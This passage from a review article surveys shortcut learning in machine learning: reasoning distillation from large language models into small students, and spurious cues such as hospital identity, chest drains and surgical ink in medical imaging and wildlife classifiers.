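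More text does not fix this. Let P be the true label probabilities, P_S the teacher's and P̂ the student's. The student's expected error is then approximately

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_S)+\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_S\,\|\,\hat P)\right].$$

Human labels can shrink the first term, but additional teacher-labelled examples can shrink only the second. When Lu and Smith queried the teacher several times with different examples in the prompt, and used the dataset's label wherever the teacher's answers disagreed, macro-F1 on the tweets recovered to 74.1.

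The students differ only in the source of their labels, so the experiment isolates the teacher's effect. But Lu and Smith did not group the test examples by a spurious feature, so the drop cannot be attributed to shortcuts. Teacher labels can also help if the developer chooses which inputs to label. In *Large Language Models as Annotators*, Bansal and Sharma (2023) selected inputs on which a pretrained model and its fine-tuned version gave very different scores. Training on a large model's labels for these inputs improved accuracy on both the original kind of data and a new kind.

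### How a student can ignore its own reasoning

In reasoning distillation, the teacher writes a chain of reasoning r for each question q, and the student learns to write r followed by the answer a. The loss has two parts:

$$-\log P(r\mid q)\;-\;\log P(a\mid q,r).$$

The reasoning comes before the answer in the text the student is trained on, but the loss on the answer doesn't force the student to use it. If the wording of the question already predicts the answer in the training data, the student can reduce the loss on the reasoning by imitating the teacher's style, and the loss on the answer by guessing from the question. It may then write sound reasoning and give an answer that contradicts it.

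The teacher's text can encourage this. *SCOTT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examined 100 explanations written by GPT-3 and found that 42% added no information to the question and 37% did not justify the answer. Jiang and colleagues (discussed below) cite an experiment by Wadhwa and colleagues in which students still improved when the teacher's reasoning was shuffled or came after the answer.

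Training on human-written explanations does not ensure that a small model's answers depend on its reasoning either. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter T5 models on explanations from people or from a 20-billion-parameter teacher. They then replaced half the words in each student's explanation at random before it answered. The student trained on human explanations lost as little as 1.1 points of accuracy on a commonsense quiz, so its answers depended little on what it had written. It was also slightly more accurate than the other students, which the researchers attribute to a spurious correlation between questions and answers.

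Their remedy, counterfactual training, has the teacher write reasoning r′ for a wrong answer a′. The student learns to give that wrong answer when the misleading reasoning precedes it, by minimising

$$-\log P(a'\mid q,r').$$

A marker tells the student which kind of example it is seeing. The same question now appears with two answers, and only the reasoning determines which one the student should give, just as the two examples in each of Román Jaimes's edited pairs differ only in their premise. The trained students followed their reasoning more closely, and their accuracy stayed about the same. Larger students were more accurate but followed their reasoning less closely.

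A student whose answers follow its reasoning could still be using a shortcut. It could choose a conclusion from a cue in the question, then write reasoning that leads to it. Wang and colleagues included a same-size baseline trained on human explanations, but they did not test questions where the usual cue points to the wrong answer.

### Learning to correct wrong reasoning

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation* (Xie, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses wrong reasoning differently. Its method, CoPeD, trains the student on two tasks. In the first, the student writes correct reasoning, the statement "the rationale is right" and the answer. In the second, the student receives a question with faulty reasoning marked as wrong and has to write a correct version. Unlike counterfactual training, CoPeD never pairs a question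 with a different answer, so a shortcut from question to answer still fits the training data.

CoPeD also weights the examples in the first task. If an example's loss is L_r on the reasoning and L_a on the answer, its weight is proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{L_r+L_a+|L_r-L_a|}{\tau}\right)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{2\max(L_r,L_a)}{\tau}\right).$$

The weight therefore depends only on the larger of the two losses. At τ = 5, the paper's best setting, an example with losses of 0.5 and 0.5 gets 2.7 times the weight of one with losses of 0.5 and 3. This reduces the influence of poor explanations. But a counterexample to a shortcut also has a high answer loss, so the method may give it less weight, whereas the product-of-experts method gives it more.

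GPT-3.5 was the teacher, and the students were Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. The students were trained on part of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 difficult tasks, and tested on the rest of it and on four other sets of reasoning and exam questions. The table gives accuracy averaged over those four sets. CasCoD is an earlier method that trains reasoning and answering as separate steps.

| Training method | Llama 2, same tasks | Llama 2, other tasks | Mistral, same tasks | Mistral, other tasks |
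|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reasoning distillation | 58.5% | 40.7% | 72.5% | 48.9% |
| Counterfactual training (SCOTT) | 43.1% | 28.7% | 31.9% | 38.2% |
| CasCoD | 60.2% | 47.3% | 70.5% | 59.4% |
| CoPeD | 69.8% | 48.7% | 75.2% | 57.7% |

CoPeD clearly beat ordinary distillation in all four columns, but its advantage over CasCoD was mostly on the training tasks, and with Mistral it did worse than CasCoD on the other tasks. Counterfactual training did worst in every column, although it had reduced accuracy only slightly in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

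The teacher, which had no training on these tasks, scored 42.6% on BIG-Bench Hard and 67.3% on the other sets. The Llama student trained with CoPeD beat its teacher by 27 points on the familiar BIG-Bench Hard tasks but trailed it by almost 19 points on the other sets. This is consistent with the student learning dataset-specific cues, but also with it learning legitimate task skills.

Xie and colleagues also had two language models judge whether each student's reasoning supported its answer. The share judged to do so was 74.2% with ordinary distillation and 81.2% with CoPeD. The study did not include a same-size student trained on human answers or reasoning, or a test that reversed the link between question and answer, so its results cannot show whether distillation increases shortcut use or how much of CoPeD's gain comes from reducing it.

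### Reasoning written backwards from the answer

When a teacher model cannot solve a problem, developers often show it the correct answer and ask for reasoning that leads to it. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of this practice in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*. They had Qwen3-8B write two correct solutions to each of 935 mathematics problems, one without seeing the answer and one working towards it, then trained a separate copy of the same model on each set.

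The copy trained on ordinary solutions scored 95.1% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, about the same as the original model. The other copy scored 78.9%. On harder olympiad problems, the first copy scored 71.7% and the second 44.4%.

Many of the harmful solutions stated the answer near the start and then justified it. This works in the training text, because its writer already had the answer, but it doesn't work on a new problem. The student learned to do the same, stating its answer in the first fifth of its reasoning 49% of the time, compared with 37% for the copy trained on ordinary solutions. When the solutions that gave the answer early were edited to delete only the line that first stated it, the accuracy of the student trained on them rose from 64.2% to 88.8%. Asking the teacher to derive the answer before stating it also removed most of the harm.

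The penalty was absent on multiple-choice questions, which may be why Wang and colleagues, whose teacher always saw the answer, did not encounter it. It also appeared in a smaller student, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, which scored 85.7% after training on the larger model's ordinary solutions and 78.9% after training on the backward ones. The student had scored 92.6% before training on either set, so both lowered its score. Lee and colleagues did not include human-written reasoning as a separate baseline, so their results do not show that people's solutions would have been better.

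A small model's answers can also improve while its reasoning gets worse. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical reasoning written by the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2. Its accuracy on exam questions rose from 72.9% to 76.3%, but the share of its reasoning steps that another model judged to contain a factual error rose from 30.6% to 50.3%. Two clinical experts found a smaller increase in errors, about 13 percentage points. Even on questions that Qwen3-8B answered correctly both before and after training, the share of steps with an error rose from 22.1% to 37.5%.

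Removing the 4% of teacher solutions written with access to the answer reduced the increase by about a quarter. The student may have learned to sound like an expert without learning the medicine behind each statement. However, Jiang and colleagues compared the student only with itself before distillation, and training on human-written explanations might have caused the same problem. A wrong step also does not prove that the answer came from a shortcut.

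### Altered problems and irrelevant cues

Distilled reasoning models sometimes use their reasoning to change their answers. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) reports that they changed their initial answer after reasoning in 65% of cases, compared with 25% for instruction-tuned models, and often corrected a mistake. But their final accuracy was often no better. The comparison also does not include students trained on human reasoning.

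Small models may learn only narrow skills from text written by large ones. In *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025), students trained on a reasoning model's solutions to hypothetical questions about code did well on similar questions, including longer ones. When the structure changed, for example from if-statements to loops, most of them did worse than before distillation. In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026), reasoning distillation lowered accuracy in most configurations, with students of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Both papers compared students with the same models before distillation, so size does not explain the losses, but they could reflect forgetting instead of shortcuts.

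Changing how a problem is presented can also have a large effect on accuracy. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered the text of olympiad problems in 13 ways. Average accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by much more for models with downloadable weights, some of which scored 0% on certain alterations. The two groups differ in size, training and developer, so the gap between them is weak evidence about distillation.

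*Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) uses more relevant changes, such as added distractors, new names and typing errors. It classes a model's success on a problem as "spurious" if the model always solves the original but loses at least 25 points of accuracy on some altered version. One of its four small models is an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The other three come from different model families or generations, so comparing them with the distilled model cannot separate the effect of distillation from that of the underlying model. Isolating the effect of distillation would require testing the same Qwen3 without it, and ideally another copy trained on human-written solutions to the same problems.

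## Shortcuts found in systems built for use

Experiments with planted or preselected shortcuts do not show whether shortcuts impair models built for practical use. The best-documented cases of this come from medical imaging, and many involve DenseNet-121, a convolutional network with about 7 million parameters that researchers often use to read chest X-rays. The X-ray models below were research versions of proposed clinical tools, while the melanoma classifier was already approved for the European market.

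### Pneumonia and the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a pneumonia detector that learned to recognise hospitals, as described in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained the model, a DenseNet-121, on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and kept 3,807 X-rays from Indiana for testing. The pneumonia rate was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

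The AUC (the chance of ranking a sick patient above a healthy one) was 0.931 on new images from the two training hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana. The network scored 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. The combined score was higher than both because, in nearly three quarters of the possible pairs of one patient with pneumonia and one without, the patient with pneumonia was at Mount Sinai and the other was at the NIH. Recognising the hospital is enough to rank those pairs correctly. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

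A network trained to identify which hospital an image came from was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH test images. To test whether pneumonia detectors use this information, Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients. Each set had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, but the cases were split differently between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC, training hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
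|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did at the training hospitals, but it did no better in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the differences within the last column are uncertain.

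In use, such a model would raise many false alarms. At a threshold that caught 38 of the 39 Indiana cases, the original network also flagged about 2,900 of the 3,768 patients without pneumonia. Training on X-rays from a single hospital would not necessarily solve the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, which the researchers learned only after inspecting the images.

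### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

Testing at an outside hospital can miss a shortcut that comes from standard medical practice. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) with a chest drain, a tube that is visible on later X-rays and that a model can use as a shortcut to the diagnosis. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) discovered this shortcut in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, when a radiologist reviewed the errors of a DenseNet-121 trained on the NIH images and noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain.

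The radiologist then labelled the drains in the test set. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Since 80% of the cases had a drain, the overall AUC of 0.87 masked the weaker performance on the rest.

An automatic search also linked the network's errors to images without drains. When the researchers clustered the pneumothorax images by the network's internal features, 17% of the images in a cluster with many errors had drains, compared with 84% in a cluster with few errors.

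*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that a model's confidence in pneumothorax was higher when a drain was present, even in patients without the condition. Better performance on images with drains is less direct evidence that the model used the drain, because those images could be easier for other reasons, such as more accurate labels.

The shortcut does the most harm to untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. A pneumothorax can be fatal if untreated but is usually benign once treated. A patient who has just arrived in an emergency department has no chest drain yet, so the model is more likely to miss the condition.

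### COVID-19 and markers on the X-ray

Early in the pandemic, many developers trained COVID-19 detectors on positive images from one source and negative images from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this approach with a DenseNet-121 in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their 408 positive images came from scientific publications and websites, and their negative images came from the NIH. The network lost half its predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in Spain. A network trained on the Spanish images, which all came from one region, also did much worse on the other dataset.

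Maps of the most influential pixels often highlighted the markers that label the patient's left or right side. To test whether these mattered, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Nearly all of 1,000 swaps of random patches had smaller effects. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to be in the positive images, also raised the predicted odds.

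At a new hospital, such a detector could clear an infected patient because of the hospital's style of marker. Testing at another hospital may also fail to reveal some shortcuts. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets, so if either is linked to COVID-19 in both, a detector that used it would score higher at the other hospital too.

Developers can also screen a dataset before training on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each detect one image property, such as sharpness, and checks whether they can separate positive from negative cases. The sharpness and contrast networks could do this in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. This method can find only shortcuts that someone has thought to test for.

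### Melanoma and surgical ink

The melanoma classifier was a convolutional network trained on more than 120,000 skin images. For *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), researchers photographed 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas with and without violet surgical ink on the skin, then cropped the ink out of the images.

| Images | Melanomas detected | Benign moles correctly classified | AUC |
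|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 95.7% | 84.1% | 0.969 |
| With ink | 100% | 45.8% | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 100% | 97.2% | 0.993 |

The ink increased the number of false alarms from 17 to 58. Because the moles were the same, differences in how hard they were to classify cannot explain the change. Cropping gave better results than the original images without ink, so it must have helped in some way besides removing the ink.

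The AUC fell by less than 0.05, even though false alarms more than tripled. Ink raised the melanoma scores in general, which changes the ranking of patients much less than it changes the number above a fixed threshold. A developer who checked only the AUC could miss most of the harm. The researchers suggest that ink was common in the melanoma images used for training. In a clinic where doctors mark suspicious moles before photographing them, these false alarms could lead to unnecessary surgery.

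### Camera traps at new sites

Biologists monitor wildlife with camera traps, which photograph passing animals automatically. Each camera stays in one place, so a classifier can learn to associate its background with the species that often appear there. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) trained an Inception-v3 network on images from ten sites in the American Southwest. They tested it on images taken at those sites on other days and on images from nine new sites in the same region.

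| Input | Error at training sites | Error at new sites |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Image cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

The overall mix of species was similar at the old and new sites, so it probably does not explain the difference. Error still more than doubled after cropping removed most of the background, so the background does not fully explain it either. Lighting, camera angle and the remaining background could all contribute. These results are good evidence that the classifier depends on the site, but they identify a particular shortcut less clearly than the ink experiment does.

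A biologist comparing animal counts at an old site and a new one could mistake classification errors for a difference in wildlife. As a remedy, Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, proposed finding animals with a general detector and then training a classifier on a small set of labelled local images. Developers still have to check for the problem, as *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) does by evaluating its wildlife classifiers on three datasets that contributed no training images.

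### Was small size the cause?

These cases show that shortcuts occur outside benchmarks, including in a marketed product. They do not show that small size causes shortcuts, because none of the studies tested a large general model on the same images. They are also weak evidence of how common the problem is, since researchers are more likely to investigate and publish striking failures. Even Zech and colleagues found a significant drop in performance at outside hospitals in only three of five comparisons.

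DeGrave and colleagues tested whether simpler models would avoid the COVID-19 shortcuts, as the work of Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues on overparameterised models might suggest. They tried AlexNet and a logistic regression on 1,024 fixed features from a DenseNet-121, and neither did better at new hospitals. They point out that the earlier work gave extra weight to rare groups, while they used ordinary training. However, neither model was a smaller network in the usual sense, since AlexNet has far more parameters than DenseNet-121 and the logistic regression used a full DenseNet-121 to produce its features. The result therefore shows that using a simpler model does not prevent shortcuts, but it does not show how the number of parameters affects them.

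### Larger pretrained models on chest X-rays

Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, compared eight foundation models (broadly pretrained models) with a small network on the same pneumothorax images. The small network, SegFormer, has 64 million parameters and was not pretrained. The researchers first kept each foundation model's image encoder fixed and trained only a simple classifier on its output. The table shows five of the foundation models.

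| Model | Parameters | Pretraining images | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SegFormer | 64M | None | 0.89 |
| DINOv2 | 87M | General | 0.870 |
| RAD-DINO | 87M | Radiology | 0.915 |
| BiomedCLIP | 195M | Biomedical | 0.877 |
| Ark+ | 195M | Chest X-rays | 0.964 |
| SigLIP2 | 428M | General | 0.871 |

The largest model in the table did slightly worse than the smallest. After the researchers fine-tuned the encoders too, only Ark+ was significantly better than SegFormer, although a comparison over five data splits can easily miss real differences.

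These scores do not show how much each model relied on chest drains. In this dataset, 74% of patients with pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 11% of those without. A rule based only on the presence of a drain would therefore have an AUC of 0.81. Li and colleagues examined small pneumothoraces with and without drains and concluded that the foundation models used drains as a shortcut.

The shortcut is much less useful for outlining the air around the collapsed lung, because a drain does not show the air's exact shape. With their weights fixed, the foundation models scored between 0.22 and 0.43 on the Dice measure of overlap, where 1 is a perfect match. SegFormer scored 0.478, and the best foundation model reached 0.476 after fine-tuning. A small specialist can therefore match much larger models where the shortcut offers little help.

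Two other studies tested CLIP-style medical models trained on X-rays and text. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) found that five of six models detected pneumothorax better in images with drains. On a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the differences ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. The exception, CXR-CLIP, had an AUC of only 0.45 for pneumothorax on another dataset, so it probably could not detect the condition at all.

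Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, trained simple classifiers on the features of MedCLIP, one of the same six models. The AUC for pneumothorax was 0.840 among patients with drains and 0.812 among patients without. This small difference does not show that MedCLIP ignores drains. All patients within a group had the same drain status, so a model that looked only for drains would score about 0.5 in both groups. The drain labels for patients without pneumothorax were also unreliable. They came from another network, which had missed drains in three of the five images that the researchers inspected. Sourget and colleagues created those labels, so their own results need similar caution.

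Pedersen and colleagues conclude that scale alone does not make models robust. But MedCLIP's image encoder is a ResNet-50 with about 26 million parameters, so the result concerns broad pretraining more than model size. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compared seven convolutional networks across four X-ray datasets. According to Pedersen and colleagues, none of the networks was consistently robust, and the datasets mattered more than the networks.

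General multimodal models can use similar cues without training on a particular hospital's labels. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026), researchers asked such a model to tell normal from abnormal chest X-rays. One of the concepts that most influenced its answers was "wiring", which included pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads. Such wires and leads suggest that a doctor already thought the patient was ill.

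### Larger pretrained models on wildlife and tissue images

Broad pretraining does not solve the camera-trap problem either. *WildIng* (Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo, 2026) reports that CLIP with a small trained adapter scored 84.8% on African camera-trap images like those it was trained on, but 16.2% on the American images collected by Beery, Van Horn and Perona. This drop is much larger than Inception-v3's, but the two are not comparable, because CLIP was tested on a new continent with different species, while Inception-v3 was tested on new sites in the same region.

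Foundation models for pathology, which analyse microscope images of tissue, have a similar problem to the pneumonia detector. Laboratories stain and scan tissue differently, so an image can reveal which medical centre it came from. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten models and found that all strongly represented the centre. Biological features outweighed the differences between centres in only one model, and only slightly. When classifiers built on these models mistook one cancer type for another, it was often because the image resembled images of the wrong type from the same centre.

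*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) describes a later comparison of 20 pathology models in which robustness had a correlation of 0.69 with the amount of training data. None of the models was fully robust, and correcting for differences in staining and between centres did not remove the loss of accuracy. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) also found no uniformly robust model, but shortcuts did less harm to models whose features reflected biology more strongly. The correlation with training data suggests that broader pretraining helps, as it did for small vision transformers on Waterbirds, but it does not isolate the effect of more parameters.
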